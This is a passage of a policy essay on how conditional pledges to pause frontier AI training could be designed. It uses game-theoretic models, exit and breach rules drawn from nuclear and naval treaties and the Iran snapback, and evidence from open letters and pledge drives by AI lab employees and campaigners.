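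Anthropic's actions since the revision are a little more encouraging than the revision itself. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models. Amodei described these steps as voluntary and unilateral. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic has also met at least one of the nonbinding safety goals it introduced with the new policy, finishing a system for finding weaknesses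 in its safeguards in October, almost three months early.

Anthropic dropped a promise that many people had counted on, and has since done some things it never promised to do. The blogger promised to publicly admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and seriously hurt its own interests by doing so. A delay until January may be too short to count as an extended pause.

### Conditions that no one expects to be met

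The opposite worry is that a government might make a conditional pledge because it expects the condition to fail. Suppose a full pause would leave a government 2 units worse off than a race, and the penalties are strong enough that it would have to keep its word. Signing the all-ten pledge earns it goodwill worth 0.1 units. It gains on balance by signing if it thinks the chance of the other nine signing is below 5 percent. At 1 percent, the expected loss is only 0.02 units, so any goodwill worth more than that would be enough reason to sign.

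An early signature on an ambitious pledge is poor evidence that a government wants a pause. A signature added after eight others is much better evidence, because the condition is then close to being met.

Some of what AI companies have said is open to this suspicion, including Hassabis's demand that every company and country join. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. Anthropic also said it would "take actions" to help build the systems this required, but did not specify the actions. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. These companies may well have been sincere, but an insincere company could have said the same things just as easily.

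A conditional pledge is more credible if signatories must give something they would not want to give if they were bluffing. They could admit inspectors and register their data centres on the day they sign, or post a bond they would lose if the condition were met and they failed to pause. The condition would also be harder to use as an excuse for not pausing if it had a closing date and required only the states that matter to take part, rather than the whole world.

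Bluffing is also risky if the penalties are real. Nine reluctant governments might all sign because each expected the tenth to refuse, and if the tenth then signed, they would all be bound to pause. But the penalty would have to be large enough to deter the reluctant governments from cheating. A government that ends up 2 units worse off under a full pause gives up 12 units by pausing, instead of 4, so it would gain 11 by cheating. An expected penalty of 4, which is more than enough for the governments in the original example, would be far too small to deter it.

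## Lapse and withdrawal after a defection

The other signatories can punish a state that breaks a pause by resuming training. This deprives the defector of the safety their restraint provided, and it requires no court or bond. But the others lose that safety too, so a pledge should specify in advance what happens to everyone's obligations when one party defects or leaves. The pledge could lapse automatically, or the remaining parties could suspend it for a time, relax their limits in proportion to the breach, or keep pausing and punish the defector some other way.

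### The pause as a repeated game

Suppose the governments in the original ten-state example choose every quarter whether to pause or race, and each values the next quarter at a fraction *d* of the present one. They all start by pausing, and if any of them races, they all race from then on. Game theorists call this strategy Grim.

A government that complies gets 6 every quarter, while one that defects gets 9 once and 0 afterwards. If *d* is one third, each quarter counts for a third as much as the one before, so complying forever is worth 6 + 2 + 2/3 + ..., or 9 in total. Complying is therefore at least as good as defecting whenever *d* is one third or more, and only a remarkably short-sighted government would have a lower *d* than that. Milder responses also deter defection, but only among more patient governments.

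| What the other nine do after a defection | Each of the nine then gets | The defector then gets | *d* needed for compliance to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pausing | 5 | 9 | No value is enough |
| Pause half as much | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2/3 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

All this assumes that the defector keeps no advantage once the others start racing. In AI, it would keep the model it had trained and whatever its researchers had learned. If that lead were worth 3 per quarter from then on, *d* would have to be at least one half for the threat of a race to deter defection. If it were worth 5, *d* would have to be at least three quarters. If it were worth 6 or more, the defector would do at least as well in the race as in the pause, so the threat would not deter any state, however patient.

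Slow detection has a similar effect. A state that cheats undetected for two years collects 9 in each of eight quarters, so *d* must be at least 0.87. The government must then value a quarter two years away at least a third as much as the present one, and a leader who expects to lose office in 18 months may not value it that highly.

### False alarms

Suppose nobody cheats, but monitors wrongly report a breach in 5 percent of quarters. If any report ends the pause for good, the pause lasts 1/0.05, or 20, quarters on average. It has about a two-thirds chance of lasting the two years that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk, but only a 13 percent chance of lasting ten. The false reports hardly affect the incentive to comply, since *d* need only rise from 0.33 to 0.35.

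Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem among firms that secretly agree to keep their output low. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so it can't tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. In their model, whenever the price falls below a trigger, the firms compete normally for a fixed period and then resume colluding. In one example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and collude 80 percent of the time. Green and Porter based these figures roughly on estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

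No firm in the model ever cheats, and every firm knows that the low prices come from weak demand. They still fight price wars, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

A pause could work the same way, with an alarm suspending it for a fixed number of quarters. The table is based on a 5 percent rate of false alarms and governments that value the future almost as much as the present.

| Chance that a quarter of cheating sets off an alarm | Shortest suspension that makes cheating unprofitable | Share of quarters spent pausing if nobody cheats |
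|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 quarter | 95% |
| 50% | 2 quarters | 91% |
| 25% | 3 quarters | 87% |
| 10% | 20 quarters | 50% |

With reasonable monitoring, short suspensions are better than a permanent lapse. But a cartel's prices can recover after a price war, whereas three months of unrestricted training produces models that still exist when the pause resumes. A government that wanted to train might even welcome a false alarm. However, governments can send inspectors to a suspicious data centre before they suspend the pause, while Green and Porter's firms had only the price as evidence.

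### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Grim has another flaw, which *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) explains. After someone cheats, all the players would do better to overlook it and start again than to punish one another forever. If they can talk, they will probably start again, and a player who expects this has less reason to cooperate. Farrell and Maskin therefore looked for agreements that survive renegotiation in two-player games. Roughly, the injured player must do at least as well by punishing the cheat as by forgiving. In a prisoner's dilemma, this is possible if the cheat cooperates for a while and lets the other player defect.

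*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) extends the idea to any number of countries, using a game with the same form as the ten-state example. Under a strategy called Getting-Even, a state that has cheated must pause while the others race, for as long as it cheated. With ten states, each of the nine punishers would get only 1 from the cheat's pause, but 6 by forgiving it and restoring the full pause. All nine would rather forgive, so the threat is not credible. With five states, a full pause also gives each state only 1, so the punishers lose nothing by punishing the cheat.

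This kind of threat can keep at most five states in the treaty, the same number that would stay without a participation clause. Barrett shows that the two limits are equal whenever a pause is worth as much to racing states as to pausing ones. The other states' harshest credible response to cheating is the same as their response to open withdrawal, so a treaty that deters withdrawal also deters cheating. However, a laboratory experiment designed to match the model gave its main predictions very limited support, so the number five shouldn't be taken too literally.

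Ten states can get around the limit if only some of them punish. Suppose four of the nine race for one quarter while the cheat and the other five pause. With six states pausing, each of the four gets 6, as much as in a full pause, so none has a reason to forgive the cheat. The cheat gets 2 instead of 6. It loses 4 after gaining 3 the quarter before, so cheating brings no net gain if *d* is at least 3/4. Unfortunately, the five innocent states that pause also get 2, and the states could easily argue over which four may race.

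Punishment is more credible when only two states matter. Suppose each pause gives both the United States and China 3 units but takes 4 from the state that pauses, so each gets 2 if both pause. If China cheated and then had to pause for a quarter while the United States trained, the United States would get 3 and have no reason to waive the punishment. China might still refuse to pause if it feared that a quarter's lead would be permanent.

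### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years on the basis of public statements, with no treaty or inspections. Before that, in March 1958, the Soviet Union had announced a halt and called on the other two to follow. They kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests that autumn.

In August, after experts from both sides had met in Geneva to discuss how to detect tests, President Dwight Eisenhower made a counter-offer. The United States would stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". It might then renew the halt a year at a time if inspections were working and disarmament talks were progressing. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower said a test halt mattered mainly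 if it led to more substantial agreements. Britain made a similar offer.

The talks began on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested twice in the next few days. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower treated the tests as releasing the United States from its offer, but continued the halt for the time being. Because he waited, the moratorium lasted 34 months after the second Soviet test, whereas under Grim it would have ended in its first week.

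In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halts on nuclear testing to the end of the year. According to Time, the Soviet Union then promised not to test "until somebody else does", which left the Americans to either resume first or let the halt continue. By December the talks had stalled over whether seismic instruments could detect underground explosions. The U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists a telegram from that month in which the physicist Harold Brown said that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing.

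In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, Eisenhower announced that the American pledge would expire two days later, leaving the country "free to resume nuclear weapons testing". He promised to give notice before any resumption and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue in the meantime. After the pledge expired, the United States continued to refrain from testing, although it had no longer promised to do so.

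France, which had made no promise either, exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union complained that a NATO ally was testing while the others negotiated, but it did not resume its own tests at once. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test, but took until April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere.

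Khrushchev could cite the French tests as a reason for resuming Soviet tests because the statements had never settled whose tests counted. The French tests were a convenient excuse, since the first had taken place 18 months earlier, and the crisis over Berlin probably had more to do with his decision. The terms of a pause should specify what happens if a country outside it starts training, because otherwise any member that wants to leave can cite that country.

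The moratorium also shows that a state can gain a head start by preparing before it defects. The Soviet Union worked in secret for weeks, then gave two days' warning. In an AI pause, a government could similarly gather chips and data and write the training code before breaking any rule. Inspectors would need to look for such preparations as well as for training.

Still, 34 months is a long time for an arrangement with no penalties. Atmospheric tests were hard to hide, and each side could expect the other to respond quickly. AI training is easier to hide, so an informal AI pause might not last as long.

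### Leaving with notice

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty in 1963 that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A party could leave with three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) describes three grounds for withdrawal that the negotiators had considered: a breach by another party, a dangerous test by a country outside the treaty, and an explosion that nobody could attribute. The first two were obvious concerns after 1961. The negotiators chose vaguer wording, partly to avoid naming countries such as China.

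The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reused this clause, adding that a departing state must also notify the UN Security Council and explain which events led it to withdraw. The state still judges those events for itself. Egypt wanted withdrawal to depend on a breach by another state or on one country supplying another with nuclear weapons. Nigeria wanted a state to have the right to leave if another state's refusal to join threatened the balance of power in its region, which would have made a condition about who joins the treaty into a ground for leaving it. Neither proposal succeeded. Nielsen and Simpson note that the negotiators gave little thought to a state leaving when no other state had done anything wrong.

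North Korea went further and used the withdrawal clause after breaking the treaty itself. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* recounts that it gave notice in March 1993, after it was caught doing undeclared plutonium work. It suspended the notice just before it took effect. In January 2003, after American officials had confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, it announced that it would leave the next day. It argued that it had already served nearly all of its notice a decade earlier, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. The three-month notice period was meant to give the Security Council time to act, but the Council had a single day, as Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal*.

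### Responding to a breach

If a treaty has no terms of its own on breach, the default rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Article 60 deals with a "material breach", meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two parties, the injured one may end or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty there are three possible responses:

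- All the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either for everyone or only in their relations with the defector.
- A party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the defector.
- Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party".

The last of these seems written for arms control and would probably apply if the United States or China secretly resumed training. It would be harder to invoke against a country with a few hundred chips.

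The other rules suit a pause less well. A government that proposes to suspend a treaty must normally give three months' notice, except in cases of "special urgency". By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100 chips outside a pause could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, so a cheat could complete seven such runs while the others waited. A government also loses its right to respond if it learns of a breach and acts as though it accepts the breach. This discourages patience like Eisenhower's in 1958. Drafters could avoid both problems, because a treaty's own terms on breach take priority over Article 60, and they could state that a government does not lose its rights by waiting.

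The 1930 London Naval Treaty allowed a more graduated response, though it applied to shipbuilding by outsiders, not to cheating by members. The United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines until the end of 1936. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but not these limits. Under Article 21, the "escalator" clause, if one of the three believed that shipbuilding by a country outside the limits threatened its security, it could raise its own limit after telling the other two by how much and why. The other two could then raise theirs in proportion.

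Britain and the United States, for example, could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers, and Japan 105,500. If Britain had added 15,000 tons in response to French shipbuilding, the United States could presumably have added 15,000 too, and Japan 10,550. The ratio between the three fleets and the limits on every other type of ship would have stayed the same.

Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The limits didn't expire until that December, but by then Japan had already walked out of the talks on replacing them. Although such a clause can help members deal with a country outside the treaty, it can't keep a member from leaving once that member no longer wants the treaty.

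### The Iran snapback

The Iran deal, whose phased start had reassured both sides, also had an unusual way of ending. If a participant told the Security Council that another was in "significant non-performance", the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here it could veto only a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran, as the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* explains.

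Britain, France and Germany (the E3) used this "snapback" shortly before it was due to expire. In a letter of 28 August 2025, the E3 (2025) said there was clear factual evidence of Iran's non-performance. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran reached an agreement with them. Iran did not, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, but governments still argued over who was entitled to use it. In Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*, opponents of the European move recalled that the United States had tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and that thirteen of the Council's fifteen members had rejected its notice. IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports Iran's argument that the E3 had also lost the right, because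 their policies amounted to leaving the deal without saying so.

Under the deal, Iran could stop meeting its commitments "in whole or in part" if the sanctions came back. After the United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018, Iran waited about a year and then exceeded one nuclear limit after another. This gradual response left room for negotiation, but the United States did not rejoin the deal.

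The snapback also made it harder to see what Iran was doing. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that Iran moved to suspend its inspection arrangement in response. In an AI pause, inspections should continue even if the limits on training lapse. Otherwise governments would be least able to see one another's programmes when they were deciding whether to race.

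### Exit terms for an AI pause

The snapback would need changes to work in an AI pause. The E3 gained no right to build weapons by accusing Iran, but a government that accuses its rival of breaking a pause might gain the right to resume training. Any government could leave within days if an accusation alone released the accuser, but if release required everyone's consent, the accused could block it, much as the United States or China could veto inspections under the MIRI draft.

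Under a better rule, an accusation would trigger an inspection, like an alarm in the trial halt described earlier, but would not by itself release any state from its pledge. The suspected site would shut immediately, and inspectors would have 14 days to examine it. The accused state could stop the 14-day countdown only by opening the site, and an accuser with no evidence would gain nothing. Someone would still have to appoint the inspectors, and the United States and China might prefer to send joint teams.

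The notice period should be longer for an honest departure. A government that gives notice and keeps pausing until the notice expires gets 6 a quarter until then and 0 afterwards, and never gets the 9, provided the others are ready to resume on the same day. Three months might be enough time for them to prepare, while the twelve in the MIRI draft would leave more time to change the government's mind. The period should restart if a state suspends its notice and later revives it, so that no state can repeat what North Korea did. A state under investigation should also have to wait for the result before it leaves, though in practice the others could only punish it for refusing.

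A small breach doesn't have to release the other states completely. If one state exceeded a computing cap by 20 percent, the others could raise their own caps by 20 percent until it returned to the limit. They would have to measure every increase from the original cap, because if each state matched the others' latest increase and overestimated it by 10 percent, the excess would double in about eight rounds. A breach that left a lasting lead would need a different remedy, because matching it afterwards wouldn't remove the lead. The defector could delete the model it had trained and stay paused while the others trained for as long as it had cheated, as under Getting-Even. It would need a strong reason to agree, such as the threat of a full race.

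Drafters must also specify what happens if membership falls below the activation threshold. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't end just because its membership drops below the number needed for entry into force, so drafters who want it to lapse must include a clause saying so. The popular-vote compact, which also limits when members can leave, has such a clause: before each election, its members are counted again to check that they still meet the threshold.

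An automatic lapse deters free-riders, but it also lets any member end the pause by accident. Suppose each of ten governments has a 1 percent chance of leaving each quarter for domestic reasons unrelated to AI. If any departure ends the pause, its expected life is about ten quarters. If the pause ends only when the United States or China leaves, its expected life is about 50 quarters, or more than 12 years.

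Drafters could therefore release everyone if the United States or China leaves, but continue the pause if a smaller state leaves, and use trade restrictions to discourage smaller states from leaving. They might also set a minimum number of smaller states that must remain. The pledge suggested earlier requires the United States, China and any five of the other eight states. If the same rule decided when the pledge ended, it would survive three of the eight leaving, and a fourth departure would release everyone.

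## Conditional pledges as evidence of hidden support

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that governments know what the others want. If they don't, a government that wants a pause may never offer to pause because it thinks no other government wants one. Even non-binding statements can then be useful, because they may show governments that favor restraint how many others do too.

### Why supporters stay silent

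The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view one doesn't hold because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Preference falsification often leads to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but think most of the others don't. An AI researcher who wants AI development to slow down may say nothing at work, and colleagues who take the silence for agreement then have more reason to keep quiet themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, the proposal for a researchers' walkout, suggests that the public makes a similar mistake, thinking the risks are smaller because the people who know AI best keep building it.

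Talking privately may not be enough. In Michael Chwe's 1999 model, as summarized in lecture slides from the University of Illinois, people revolt only if enough others will, and they know how willing someone is only if that person has told them. Suppose four governments, A, B, C and D, would each pause if sure that at least three of the four would. They form a ring, and each has told its two neighbours that it is willing. A has heard from B and D, so it knows that three governments, including itself, are willing.

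But B has heard only from A and C, and A knows nothing about C. If C were unwilling, B would know of only two willing governments and would keep racing. The same goes for D. A therefore can't rely on either neighbour to pause, so it races, and the other three race for the same reason. All four know that enough governments are willing, but none knows that its neighbours know it. If A, B and C had met in one room, they would have paused, because it would have been common knowledge that enough governments were willing. Each would have known it, known that the others knew it, and so on.

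The British campaign group ControlAI has tried to create common knowledge among politicians. It began briefing UK parliamentarians in September 2024 and asked each to support a public statement about the risk of extinction from superintelligence, according to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI says about half of those it briefed did, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 supporters by July. Each new supporter made it easier for ControlAI to tell the next lawmaker that others had already signed.

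### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. This differs from a treaty's threshold, which is the number of signatures needed to activate it.

In his best-known example, 100 people are standing in a square. One will riot alone, one will riot after seeing one other person do so, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead needs to see two others riot, the first still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Almost identical crowds can therefore behave very differently, which makes a lack of visible action poor evidence of a lack of support.

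Conditional pledges can repair a broken chain like this. Suppose the 100 people tell an organizer their thresholds instead of watching one another, and the organizer looks for the largest group whose conditions are all met, as in Heitzig's scheme. In the second crowd, that group is all 100, because each person would be joined by 99 others and nobody requires more. The method would work even if everyone had a threshold of 50, when nobody would have started by watching the others.

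But pledges can't make up for someone who refuses outright. If the second person won't riot under any circumstances, the person who needs 99 others drops out, then the one who needs 98, and so on until only the first is left. A pledge drive can work despite refusals only if some people's conditions can be met without the people who refuse.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can also make cascades less fragile. In the crowd that produced one rioter, suppose each of the other 99 people has a 1 percent chance of joining in on impulse. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one will, and a second rioter is enough to bring in everyone else. The equivalent in AI might be a minister or chief scientist who speaks up before it is safe.

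### How far people underestimate one another

The best evidence that people underestimate support for collective action comes from climate policy. The Global Climate Change Survey interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. It asked whether they would give 1 percent of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many of their fellow citizens they thought would. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that 69 percent were willing, but people guessed that only 43 percent were. The average guess was too low in every country.

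People who guessed higher were also more willing to give. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance that they would contribute. If higher guesses make people more willing to give, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points.

Experts also underestimate public support for climate action. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, surveyed people at the 2024 meeting of the UN's main environmental forum. The attendees' underestimates were about as large as the public's, according to Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds*. Negotiators on AI might likewise think voters at home would object to a pause when most would welcome it.

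Newer experiments cast doubt on whether correcting these beliefs changes behaviour. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. One asked people whether they would donate 1 percent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, then gave them the chance.

| | Actual share | Average guess |
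|---|---|---|
| Said they would donate | 37% | 34% |
| Donated | 4% | 23% |

People tended to guess too low when the true share was high and too high when it was low. They can therefore underestimate wide support even when no one is hiding it. In two further surveys, telling people that 68 percent were willing to donate made them say they were more willing themselves, but had no obvious effect on how much they gave. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* reports a similar result from Germany, where learning about wide support for climate policy had little effect on people's own beliefs or intentions.

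Finding hidden supporters is therefore not enough to produce a pause. A poll showing that most governments privately favoured one would be like the 37 percent who said they would donate. A conditional pledge that is hard to get out of comes closer to measuring the 4 percent.

Polls on AI seem to have focused on what people think rather than what they believe others think. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a survey of 1,330 US adults in which two thirds said the government had done too little to rein in AI, with little difference between the parties. We can't tell from this whether those people know they are in the majority.

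### What the employees' letter revealed

The signers of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They don't promise to stop work, and the letter doesn't bind their employers. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026).

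*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, on the day it launched, 28 July 2026. It had 1,171 the next day, according to an archived copy, and 1,386 by 19 September. More than four fifths of the September signatories had signed by the end of the first day, which looks more like private canvassing than a cascade of people signing after they saw the list. Publication may still have encouraged some important people to join, since Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed later.

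Signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But signing didn't mean the same thing at every company. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Signing therefore took little courage at either company, and a few employees may even have signed to please their bosses.

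On the day of the launch, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. Sixty-two Meta employees signed the letter anyway, including the company's chief AI scientist. Their signatures are better evidence of private conviction than the 533 from Anthropic. The blogger found xAI conspicuously missing. Its employees may have disagreed with the letter or been afraid to sign it.

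The wording also makes the signatures hard to interpret, because people could sign whether they wanted a slowdown soon or only the option of one. One OpenAI signer wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while another wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's security problems to readers and the end of humanity to signers. The letter made it common knowledge that more than a thousand insiders want a way to slow down, but not how many would use it or when. Even so, thezvi called the letter strong evidence of more support than people had thought, and reported that it had made the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo substantially more optimistic.

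### A walkout and a march

Signers of the walkout pledge, proposed in May 2026, would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab also signed. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* does not specify *K* or *N*. It lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Requiring *N* people at each lab protects researchers from stopping while a rival carries on, but it also lets the least willing lab block a walkout. If the letter's launch-day signatures had been pledges and *N* had been 100, there would have been no walkout because only 62 people had signed at Meta, even though 1,116 had signed at the four largest American companies. The condition would also require 100 pledges at xAI and at each of two Chinese labs, where employees may face government scrutiny as well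 as dismissal. Even in the United States, a researcher on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

Signers could take leave, or stay at work and do only safety research. This makes the pledge easier to keep but weaker as evidence, since someone who had already planned a sabbatical could sign without giving anything up.

MIRI has an open pledge with a much higher threshold. It is asking people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence, and will schedule the march only if 100,000 do. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explains that although a large march can be powerful, a small one can send the wrong message.

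The pledge had 711 names in early 2026, when its designer wrote *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*. The designer hoped that once it passed 1,000, visitors might start to think the march could happen and sign-ups might speed up. By 31 May it had 1,056 names, about 1 percent of what it needed. At that pace it would take most of a century to reach its target, although MIRI had not yet tried hard to promote it.

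Readers of the designer's post disagreed about whether to start with a smaller march. One would fly to Washington to join 100,000 people but not 10,000. Another argued that a march of 10,000 would attract more people to the next one, as happened in Moscow in 2011, when a rally of at least 50,000 led to a larger one. The designer replied that the Moscow protests had started with far more than 10,000 people, and that one big march is easier to ask for than a series. Granovetter's model suggests that the answer depends on how people's thresholds are distributed. A small march helps if many people would join 10,000 others. But if most would join only a march of close to 100,000, small marches recruit hardly anyone, and a conditional pledge may be the only way to find out how many would come.

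### Names, tallies and sealed pledges

Organizers can publish supporters' names, publish only a count, or keep everything sealed until the threshold is reached.

| Design | What rivals see before the threshold | What employers see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Who supports the pledge at each lab | Which of their staff signed | People with the most to lose stay away |
| Anonymous tally | How many support it, perhaps by lab | How strong the feeling is, but not whose | Outsiders have to trust the count |
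| Sealed pledges | Nothing | Nothing | Early supporters can't encourage others |

The employees' letter combines named and anonymous signatures, and the march page shows only a total. The walkout's organizers would keep names secret until the condition was met but publish a tally for each lab under a code, such as 27 at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B". With only seven labs, people would probably guess which code stood for which lab. An employer that saw its count approaching the threshold could then warn staff or hire replacements, and a rival could prepare to take advantage. Organizers could reduce this risk by publishing broad ranges once a month instead of exact counts.

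Fully sealed pledges are technically possible. Cryptographers can split a key so that any 50 holders can open a file together, but 49 learn nothing about its contents. The American nonprofit Callisto uses a simpler version for reports of sexual assault, acting on a match only when more than one survivor has named the same perpetrator. If workers used sealed pledges to organize a walkout, all the names would be revealed together, so no employer could single out the first person to sign.

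Secrecy makes it harder to check who has signed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs open letters on AI, verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates, has a person review signatures, and contacts some signers directly. People can also complain if they find their names wrongly included on a public list, but not if the pledge is anonymous. One early supporter of the Washington march admitted entering the same name and email address twice and didn't know whether the site had counted both.

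A walkout pledge would need proof of employment. The obvious proof is a message sent to a work address, but the employer may be able to read it, and the proposal's author doubts that any method of checking work addresses is free of risk. A company could also plant false pledges to make its rivals' researchers walk out. Requiring pledges from *N* people at every lab helps guard against this, because no company could meet the condition using only its own staff.

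A drive that visibly fails can discourage later ones. In the crowdfunding experiments, students who saw little money come in early were less likely to give afterwards. How bad a failure looks depends partly on how safe it was to sign. Suppose 8 percent of a lab's researchers sign. If only one supporter in ten would sign a public list, 80 percent may support the cause. If eight in ten supporters would sign a sealed pledge, the same result implies that only 10 percent do. A safer design measures support better, but it also makes it harder for organizers to blame a poor result on fear of signing.

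The walkout's author thinks that even a failed pledge would strengthen the case for government action by showing that researchers won't restrain the industry themselves. Opponents could just as easily argue that the experts see no emergency. But failure doesn't always end a movement. An open letter calling for a six-month pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures in March 2023, but no major lab paused. Three years later, more than a thousand lab employees signed a milder letter.

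### What a government reveals by making an offer

A binding conditional offer reveals more about a government's position than a vote for a resolution on AI safety or a speech about the dangers, which need not show what it would do if its rivals stopped. Suppose the cost of pausing differs between the states in the ten-state example, and one offers to pause if six states in total do. It would get 6 minus its cost if they did, so if it expects a full race otherwise, it would make the offer only if its cost were below 6. A state that insists on all ten reveals only that its cost is below 10. It may be reluctant to pause, or it may be keen to pause and hoping to prevent free-riding.

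By naming particular states in its offer, a government also shows whose restraint it thinks it needs. Several governments might discover that they were all waiting for the same two countries, which they could not have learned from a unanimous vote for "responsible AI".

A government may still prefer to make its offer privately. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a president who publicly offered to stop training could cause a crash before China replied. A public offer would also give domestic opponents time to organize, and a public refusal would embarrass the president. A private offer is easier to withdraw and easier for the other side to accept without seeming to give in.

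Keeping an offer secret from the public doesn't help with bargaining, though, because the government that seems less worried about AI gets better terms. An eager American offer would weaken the US position even if only Beijing saw it. Both governments could instead give their terms to a mediator who would announce a deal only if the terms were compatible. They could still exaggerate what they needed, but if the attempt failed, neither would learn the other's exact terms.

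The Cuban missile crisis shows that a private offer can help end a standoff while hiding a concession from the public. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, but that Moscow must not reveal this part of the deal. Both sides removed their missiles. For years, much of the world believed that President Kennedy had won by standing firm, because few people knew what he had conceded.

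A secret offer might similarly suit the United States and China, since each needs to know only whether the other is willing. It would do little for a pause that needs many states. If governments told only their closest partners that they were willing, they would be in the same position as the four in the ring. Each would know of enough support but be unable to rely on it.
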